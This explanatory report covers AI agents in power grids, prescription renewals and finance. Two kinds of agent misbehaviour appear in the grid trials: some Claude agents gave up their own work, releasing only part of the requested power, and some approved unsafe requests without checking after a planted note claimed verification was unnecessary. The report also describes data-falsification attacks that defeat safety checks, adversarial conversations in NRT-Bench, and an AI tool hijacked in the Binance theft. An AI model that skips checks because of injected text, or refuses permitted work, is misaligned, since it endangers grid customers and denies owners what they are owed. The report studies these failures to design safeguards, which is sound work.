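| Every line can carry this much less than recorded | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm because high and low readings partly cancelled out. Errors in the lines' ratings all pointed the same way.

Xia examined the effects of deliberately corrupted data. Xia calls the result a shared-evidence failure because the proposer and the check rely on the same false picture of the grid, so their agreement is not evidence that the proposal is sound. Using a different model for the check would not prevent this common-cause failure, since the fault is in the data.

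Engineers usually give voltage as a fraction of its intended value. The upper limit in Xia's study is 1.050, or 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Suppose that false data makes the estimated voltage 1.030 when the true voltage is 1.045, and that raising the solar cap will add 0.012.

| Starting point for the check | Voltage before | Expected rise | Predicted result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
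| Corrupted estimate | 1.030 | 0.012 | 1.042 | Approve |
| Accurate independent meter | 1.045 | 0.012 | 1.057 | Reject |

The real result of approval is 1.057. A more careful agent with only the same estimate would not help, and neither would a human approver whose screen showed 1.030. CISA's advice to train staff to use alternative sensors is therefore useful for approvals as well as emergencies.

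### Xia's test with independent meters

Xia built two versions of a standard 123-bus feeder, a local network that carries power from a substation to customers. One represented the true grid, which was not directly visible to either the proposer or the check. The other was the operator's model of it. The feeder had 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Each of the 1,654 cases was a request for two to five of these systems to export more power. Xia set the amounts so that every request would put the highest voltage near the limit, between 1.040 and 1.065.

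With unfalsified data, an ordinary check approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who could falsify the solar systems' reports without triggering the standard tests for bad data. The same check approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests tested under this attack.

Adding a safety margin, the obvious remedy, performed poorly. Lowering the limit by 0.5% still let through 71% of unsafe requests and rejected 51% of safe ones. Lowering it by 1% let through 22% of unsafe requests but rejected every safe one, because all the safe requests were within 1% of the limit.

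Xia's improved check also reads the voltage from four customers' smart meters, which the simulated attacker could not alter. It selects the points where it expects the change to raise the voltage most. If *y* is the reading at one of those points and *r* the predicted rise, the check approves only when

*y* + *r* ≤ 1.050

at all four. It may also carry out part of the change first and compare the actual rise with the prediction. This version approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, and none that would have taken the voltage above 1.055. With so few unsafe cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 7.3%.

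The check's performance depended heavily on how it used the readings. When it only looked for a suspicious difference between them and the estimate, 58% of unsafe requests passed, because small falsifications were hard to distinguish from ordinary meter error. Feeding the readings into the state estimator also worked less well than the direct check, because the estimator combined them with the false data. With both methods set to reject about 10% of safe requests, the estimator let through 32% of unsafe ones and the direct check let through 8%. The estimator did nearly as well as the direct check once Xia gave the solar systems' reports very little weight, but an operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

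Under normal conditions, the improved check rejected 22% of safe requests. Meter error explains most of these rejections. For example, if the true voltage is 1.036 and rises by 0.012, the result is 1.048, which is safe, but a meter that reads 0.003 too high puts it at 1.051, which is over the limit. Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections, because each extra reading is another chance for an error to push the result over the limit. Going from one meter to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests that passed from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests that failed from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters reduced both kinds of error.

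A false rejection costs a solar owner income, which is usually a much smaller harm than damaged equipment. Xia suggests sending rejected requests to an operator along with the result that failed. If 100 safe requests near the limit arrived each day, the operator would have about 22 extra reviews, enough to contribute to the oversight saturation that Reid and colleagues describe. The burden should be much lighter in practice, because the check almost never rejects requests well below the limit.

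### Attacks that beat the improved check

Those results came from false data designed to fool the ordinary check. Xia then let the simulated attacker tailor the data to each check. The attacker knew each check's rules and settings but not the meter readings. Of 143 new unsafe requests, 87% passed the improved check. That check took the starting voltage from independent meters, but it still relied partly on the solar systems' own reports to predict the voltage rise.

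Xia changed the check to calculate the rise from the limits the operator had set. Tailored attacks then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator that used the same meters. Most of the unsafe requests that still passed would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, only 1.7% passed. The simulated attacker chose from a fixed pool of 18 candidates, so a more inventive attacker might do better. Anyone relying on such a check would need to trace where every figure in its calculation comes from, including predicted ones.

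Innocent mistakes in the records were harder to guard against than the original attack. Power networks usually have three live wires, called phases, and a utility's records may list a solar system on the wrong one. In those cases, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved check approved 12%. Smart meters helped less because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on, so meter data can still contain the mistake even if a hacker can't alter it.

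### Trials with Claude models

These tests all examined the check. To see how agents themselves would behave, Xia put three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in the proposer's role. Before deciding, the models could consult the estimate, predict the effect of a change, read independent meters and try a small step. Labels showed where each tool's data came from. Xia did 1,500 runs across 150 simulated cases.

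Under false data, the ordinary check, a script that trusted the estimate, approved every unsafe request. Xia expected the agents to fail in the same way, but none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests took the voltage over the limit. They read the independent meters in at least 89% of runs, although nobody had told them to. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, and the labels may have made the false data easier to spot than it would be in a real control room.

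This habit sometimes failed when Xia repeated the trial with a note in the data, supposedly from the company managing the solar systems, stating that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Xia also cites *NRT-Bench*, a 2026 study in which sustained adversarial conversations led teams of language-model operators in a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions.

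The agents were also overcautious. In safe cases with honest data, they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested, compared with 96% when the improved check screened the trusting script's requests. These figures come from only 23 cases, but they suggest that an agent could avoid accidents partly by doing less of its job.

When Xia applied the improved check to the agents' decisions, it removed seven violations and added none. A further trial tested whether the check had to be compulsory. Haiku and Sonnet could call it as a tool, and in half of the runs the simulated grid refused any change the check had not approved. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe requests each, though differences that small could easily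 be due to chance.

A script that never called the check caused 72 violations when the check was optional. When the check was compulsory, the script caused none, but it also released no power. The case for enforcing the check is strong because a utility cannot know beforehand whether an update or a misleading note will make its agent behave more like the script, and for the Claude models the requirement reduced the safe power released by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

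Enforcement could not correct the check's errors. Nearly all of the remaining violations came from solar systems recorded on the wrong phase, and the check had approved them. The utility would have to correct its records first, or find a measurement that does not depend on them.

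## Healthcare

Most AI in healthcare advises clinicians or does their paperwork, and leaves the decisions to them. Utah is testing more autonomous software from a company called Doctronic that renews prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each one and later without. Early results show that doctors usually agree with the software. But the most common serious mistake in AI medical advice is leaving out something the patient needed, such as a blood test, and a doctor who sees only what the software collected may miss it too.

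### How a renewal can go wrong

A 68-year-old who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, might have no refills left and request more. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium and sometimes harms the kidneys, so doctors check both with a blood test. This patient feels well, has changed doctors and has not had the test for two years. An agent handling the request would go through five steps.

| Step | What the agent does | How an error can enter | Who might notice |
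|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Retrieves a list of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed | The list contains no test results or doctors' notes | Someone with the full record |
| Missing information | Asks the patient about symptoms and illnesses | Failing kidneys often cause no symptoms, so the patient reports none | A doctor who asks about the last test |
| Judgement | Compares the answers with guidelines | It treats "no problem reported" as "no problem" | A doctor who reviews the case from scratch |
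| Order | Sends the renewal to a pharmacy | The drug and dose are right, but nobody orders the blood test | Perhaps the pharmacist |
| Follow-up | Waits for the next request | Nobody measures the patient's blood pressure or kidney function | A hospital, months or years later |

An omission is harder to detect than a wrong order. A pharmacist can question a wrong dose on a prescription, but a missing blood test isn't recorded anywhere. Most patients who miss the test will be fine because their kidneys were healthy, so the good outcome hides the mistake. When a patient is harmed, it may happen a year later in a hospital with no record of who renewed the drug, and the harm may look like ordinary disease. A health service that relies on complaints or bad outcomes to find its errors will therefore undercount them.

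The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a dispensing record may lack, including laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a single dose, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. Asking the patient can fill only some of these gaps. As a pharmacy expert pointed out in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but Doctronic's software cannot.

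### How often AI advice leaves something out

Wu and colleagues' *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured how often AI advice could hurt a patient. It used real electronic consultations, in which a doctor had asked a specialist at an academic medical centre for help, rather than exam questions. Expert physicians judged the possible actions in each case, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, so that the benchmark could penalise both harmful recommendations and the omission of necessary ones. The benchmark draws on 12,747 of these judgements across ten specialties.

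According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on automated ratings of medical harm, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. The worst performer gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across all the systems, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. The harm was only potential because no patient received the advice, and a doctor might have ordered a missing test anyway.

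Doctors also omit things, and in the first version of the study the best models scored about ten percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians. The results therefore give little reason to keep AI out of consultations and more reason to change how doctors supervise it. A doctor reading a proposed order can spot a wrong dose but will rarely notice a missing referral. To catch that, the doctor has to work through the case independently.

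Omissions also vary between models. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions in 60 clinical scenarios from 0 to 4, with higher scores being worse. In one scenario about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, Llama 4 averaged 2.0, and four other models averaged 0.2 or less. In several other scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0 while most of the other models did worse. A hospital that changes its model could therefore get different omissions even if the average score stays the same.

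### Advising a clinician and acting alone

The best evidence from live care is about AI that assists clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool ran in the background while a clinician filled in the record. It showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible error looked, and the clinician decided how to respond.

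The study covered 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. For every 100 visits with diagnostic errors in the group without the tool, there would be about 84 in a comparable group with it. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many patients later said they felt better.

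The true effect may be smaller than the study found. The raters worked from written records, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, co-wrote the study with Penda. Penda also had to coach its clinicians to respond to the warnings, so a clinic that simply installed the tool might benefit less. Clinicians could ignore the tool's bad suggestions, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the tool changed treatments itself.

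Trials of agents that act are much smaller. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a voice assistant that told them how to adjust their insulin. After eight weeks, 81% of the assistant's group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The assistant followed a dosing protocol that a clinician had chosen, and each new blood-sugar reading showed whether the last adjustment had worked. Few medical decisions provide such quick feedback, and a trial of 32 people is far too small to reveal a rare dangerous error.

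### Two older tests

Autonomous medical AI is older than language-model agents. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year, without a doctor interpreting the images first.

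The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs. They decided in advance that the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with significant disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%. The researchers compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had better images and so could find disease that the software's photographs did not show. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system that year.

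Epic, a health-record software company, offered its customers a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. In 1,000 stays at the hospital they studied, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would raise an alert for about 180 patients, only 22 of whom had sepsis, and would miss the other 44 patients with sepsis. A hospital could have discovered this by first running the model on its own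 patients without showing staff the alerts. Epic later overhauled the model.

The eye system had a narrow task and passed a trial in ordinary clinics before it went on sale. The evidence for the sepsis model was its developer's own figures, which did not match results at another hospital. Like the eye trial, Utah's pilot limits what the software may do, but so far its evidence is closer to the sepsis model's.

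### What Utah allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules so that companies could test AI. In October 2025, the office and Doctronic signed an agreement that lets the company's software authorise prescription renewals during a 12-month period, which can be extended once by up to 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

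The software can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The signed list includes treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control pills. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan, or handle controlled substances, injectable drugs or short courses of antibiotics.

The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is hard to reconcile with the drugs on it. In its own memorandum, the state notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the signed list. It also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, which makes the body shed water and salt, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

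A patient first proves who they are and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue tests. If the request passes, the software sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

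The software must hand over to a doctor licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. These triggers are sensible, but the automatic ones work only when there is a sign of trouble. The lisinopril patient has no symptoms and an unchanged dose, so whether the software hands over the case depends on how it treats an overdue blood test.

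The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software issues renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't set a pass mark for moving to the next phase or a result that would automatically stop the pilot. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. Even 250 flawless cases would be weak evidence that the software doesn't make an error that seriously harms one patient in several thousand.

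Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of decisions in the second phase, but the agreement requires review of every decision.

### What the first results show

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give roughly these numbers:

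| Software's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| Hand over | Reviewer agreed | 193 |
| Hand over | Reviewer thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first reviewer therefore agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had not approved it, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second reviewers had also examined the 655 approved requests, they might have questioned some of them.

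The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. The company's reviewers also based their judgment of whether a renewal was appropriate on the information the software had gathered. This resembles the weakness in Xia's simulated power grid, where the agent and the safety check relied on the same corrupted data. If the software's information omits a decline in a patient's kidney function, a doctor reading its summary has no reason to object to the renewal.

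The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging if doctors' usual practice is the standard, but two doctors who quickly renew a prescription from the same sparse record will also agree, and both can overlook the same test.

The software's caution is a good sign. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results very reasonable and welcomed overcaution in a new system. But overcaution can leave a patient without medicine while waiting for the doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This could also let through more renewals that doctors would have stopped, so agreement rates measured before the change would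 no longer describe the system in use.

Doctronic also advertises a higher figure, saying its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). In its proposal to the state, the figure comes from a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. Treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of those cases, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent-care visits are mostly for new complaints, so the figure provides little evidence that the system can judge whether a long-term drug is still right for a patient.

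About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between doctors and software as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that attacked the system had found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Even those may not show whether patients would have done as well without the pilot, because it has no comparison group.

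### Critics and the state

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without being reassessed may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

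The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the service already met the normal standard of care. It also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This is a fairly strong reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not address the board's larger objection, which concerns what happens once doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

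In its May memorandum, the state made the broader defence that many renewals already happen with little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can supply a 30-day emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. But the state also conceded much of the critics' case. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may know them, and missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

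The state considered requiring the software to obtain the patient's full health record or arrange a free video visit with a doctor before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and let patients decline, because a strict rule would exclude some of the people with the worst access to care. But the patients who decline may also have more unknown health problems than others, so they could be a good group for doctors to keep reviewing in full.

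The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and screening people taking blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill. Those patients would also see a doctor at about 90 days. The slides to the board later listed removing one drug and setting better requirements for health records among the improvements to the pilot.

Doctronic told Fortune that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. But the state found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals, and its slides list changes to the terms among the improvements.

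The American College of Physicians (2026) said in a June letter that agreement between doctors and the software does not by itself establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether the software misses clinically significant issues. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. To provide that evidence, outside doctors could examine a random sample of patients using their full records and up-to-date tests, then compare their decisions with the software's. This would cost much more than reading summaries, but it could find issues the software missed.

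In July the pilot was still in its first phase, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October, Utah approved three more health pilots. These would have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which would address one weakness of Doctronic's early results.

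In one of the new pilots, Nolla Health may use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. Unlike with a renewal, no doctor will have already chosen the treatment, but the software can select only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. A mistake with these treatments should usually do less harm than an unsuitable blood thinner, so this pilot is not necessarily riskier than one for renewals.

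### Whether doctors keep their skills

Every version of the Utah plan relies on doctors to take the difficult cases, but doctors may get less practice if software handles the routine ones for years. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations.

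One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before doctors began using it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the fall was due to lost skill, about six more patients in every 100 examined without AI would leave with all their adenomas undetected.

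The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors might find fewer growths. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the study does not show what happens to trainees who never learn to work without AI. It also covers only a few months and a visual skill, so its findings may not apply to tasks such as renewing prescriptions. Still, it is a good reason for a clinic to keep some routine cases for its doctors and track how well the doctors do.

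### What the federal regulator requires

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The evidence required before sale depends on the device's risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category, as the maker of the eye system did. High-risk devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

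In 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software that advises health professionals who can independently review the reasons for the advice. The FDA took a more permissive view of such tools in its January 2026 guidance, but the exemption still does not cover software that advises patients directly. An agent that interviews a patient and sends an order to a pharmacy is therefore unlikely to qualify.

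A medical device maker usually needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise planned changes in advance. The maker's plan must describe each change, its risks and how the maker will test it. This works well for adapting an eye-screening system to a new camera, but less well for an agent built on a general-purpose model, because nobody can list beforehand how the agent's behaviour will change when the supplier replaces the model. The device maker would have to stay on the old version or seek a new review.

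General-purpose agents also make intended use harder to determine. A chatbot sold for general use may fall outside the FDA's rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. But a company that puts the same model into a service for renewing heart prescriptions has given it a medical purpose. The FDA would then have to assess a system that can produce almost any answer, whereas the eye software could return only a few.

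Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Discussing the Nolla pilot, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. In practice, that leaves the agreement with Utah as the main control on Doctronic's pilot.

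Utah is considering several long-term arrangements. One would treat an AI system somewhat like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, and the system would then enter a "digital residency" under state supervision. Another would require evidence from structured clinical trials. Under the residency model, an agent's scope could grow as it demonstrates competence. However, an agent, unlike a doctor, can change overnight through a software update, so its licence would need to lapse or trigger new tests when the model changes.

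### The harm of having no doctor

Refusing to automate prescription renewals also harms patients. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, and says 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Medical Economics (2026) reports survey data, cited by Doctronic, showing that new patients in large US cities wait an average of about 26 days to see a doctor, which is a long time for someone about to run out of blood-pressure tablets.

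The best evidence that autonomous AI can help with access comes from eye screening. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. When most patients never have the more accurate test, a slightly less accurate one that they complete can be better for them.

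The case is weaker for renewals, at least in Utah. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medicines to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them. Pharmacists can already provide a 30-day emergency supply. According to its proposal, Doctronic also has more than 100 doctors in Utah who see patients by video for $39. Many users can therefore choose between the software and a remote doctor, and the software is faster and cheaper. For people who lack the money or time to see a doctor, that difference may still determine whether they take their medicine.

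The balance depends on how many users would otherwise go without. Suppose a gap in treatment seriously harms one patient in 200. Suppose also that 3% of automated renewals are inappropriate, and that one in 100 of those causes serious harm that a doctor would have prevented. These are illustrative figures, except that 3% matches the share of recommended renewals that neither of Doctronic's reviewers accepted. For 10,000 renewals:

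| Users who would otherwise run out | Serious harms prevented | Serious harms caused |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 |

The same software could do harm in a city where most users have a doctor and save lives in a rural county where many don't. The state acknowledges it does not know how the pilot's users differ from other patients. Doctronic could help by asking each user, before the renewal, when they last saw a doctor and what they would do without the service.

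## Finance

For decades, trading firms have let software place orders without individual human approval, and two well-documented accidents show how this can fail. In 2012, one firm's faulty program cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2010, many firms' programs, most of them working as designed, together drove some share prices down to a penny. Existing rules are better at preventing errors within one firm than harmful interactions between many firms' programs, and AI agents built on the same few models could make those interactions worse.

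### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a pension fund tells an AI agent to sell $10 million of shares by the end of the day. The agent reads prices and news, decides how fast to sell, and sends an order to a broker. The broker's software checks the order against limits on price, size and credit. A router then splits it into smaller orders and sends them to several exchanges, where a program matches each one with the best available offer to buy. At that moment the fund has a binding contract. A clearing house guarantees the trade, and in the United States the shares and the money normally change hands one business day later.

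The fund can freely cancel a sell order until a buyer accepts it. After that, it can usually undo the sale only by buying the shares back at the current price. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made at absurd prices, but they don't cancel a trade just because a fund regrets it.

A payment can be even harder to undo. If an agent pays a false invoice through an instant payment system, the money arrives within seconds and the fraudster can move it on. Cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the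 only new element was this tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

### What agents do in 2026

Most AI in finance still supports staff. In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2024, 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That share has probably risen since. Visa and Mastercard introduced services in 2025 that let agents pay for purchases. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) notes that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI tools for setting prices.

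The US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Leading hedge funds are also increasingly adopting AI, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rebalance portfolios, run stress tests and monitor compliance.

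Much of the public evidence on language-model agents that trade comes from research prototypes. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) found 80 studies that tested such systems on past data, in simulation or in live markets, of which only 47 explicitly modelled the cost of trading. An agent that gains 0.05% on each trade before costs loses money if each trade costs 0.1%, so published profits don't show that an agent is ready to use. Tests on past prices also omit other traders' responses, because those prices stay the same whatever the agent does.

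### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its troubles began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

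In July 2012 Knight installed new software in stages for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The software reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg, and a technician failed to install it on one of eight servers. Installing in stages is normally good practice, but the exchange's programme only began on 1 August, so the earlier stages gave Knight little chance to discover the fault.

That morning the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

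| What went wrong | What could have stopped it | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| One server kept the old code | A second person checking the installation | No procedure requiring this |
| 97 emails before the market opened mentioned a Power Peg error | Alerts that staff must answer | Messages that staff generally did not read |
| The router kept trading for customers whose orders were complete | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Another system that knew the orders were complete but did not inform the router |
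| Unwanted positions reached billions | A company-wide limit that automatically blocks new orders | A $2 million limit on one account, with no link to the order system |
| Staff tried to repair the system while it traded | A rule for when to disconnect | No guidance |

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old code there too. A utility or hospital that plans to roll back to an earlier version of an agent should therefore test the rollback as well.

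Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011 it ran a weekend exercise with test data, then mistakenly used the same data to quote live prices on Monday, losing nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule requiring brokers to control their access to markets.

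The error changed the prices other traders got, making some worse and others better. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

### How an error spreads

A price fall can force investors to sell even if they know a mistake caused the fall. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and borrowed $80 million to buy them. Its lender requires the fund's own stake to be at least 20% of the value of the shares. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the stake is $15 million. To get back to 20%, the fund must sell $20 million of shares, leaving it with $75 million. Those sales push prices down further, which may force other funds to sell.

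If each fall causes selling that leads to a further fall *k* times as large, an initial fall of *x* grows to

*x* + *kx* + *k*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than 1. An initial fall of 2% becomes 4% when *k* is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.8. If *k* reaches 1, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading.

*k* can rise quickly when buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further, or when many firms use similar models, because more of them sell in response to the same fall in price.

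### The flash crash, 2010

The withdrawal of buyers and a feedback loop both contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes markets already unsettled that afternoon by fears about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index.

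The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If the number of contracts other traders exchanged in a minute rose from 10,000 to 20,000, its target rose from 900 to 1,800, even if nobody new wanted to buy. The sale took 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts using methods that considered price.

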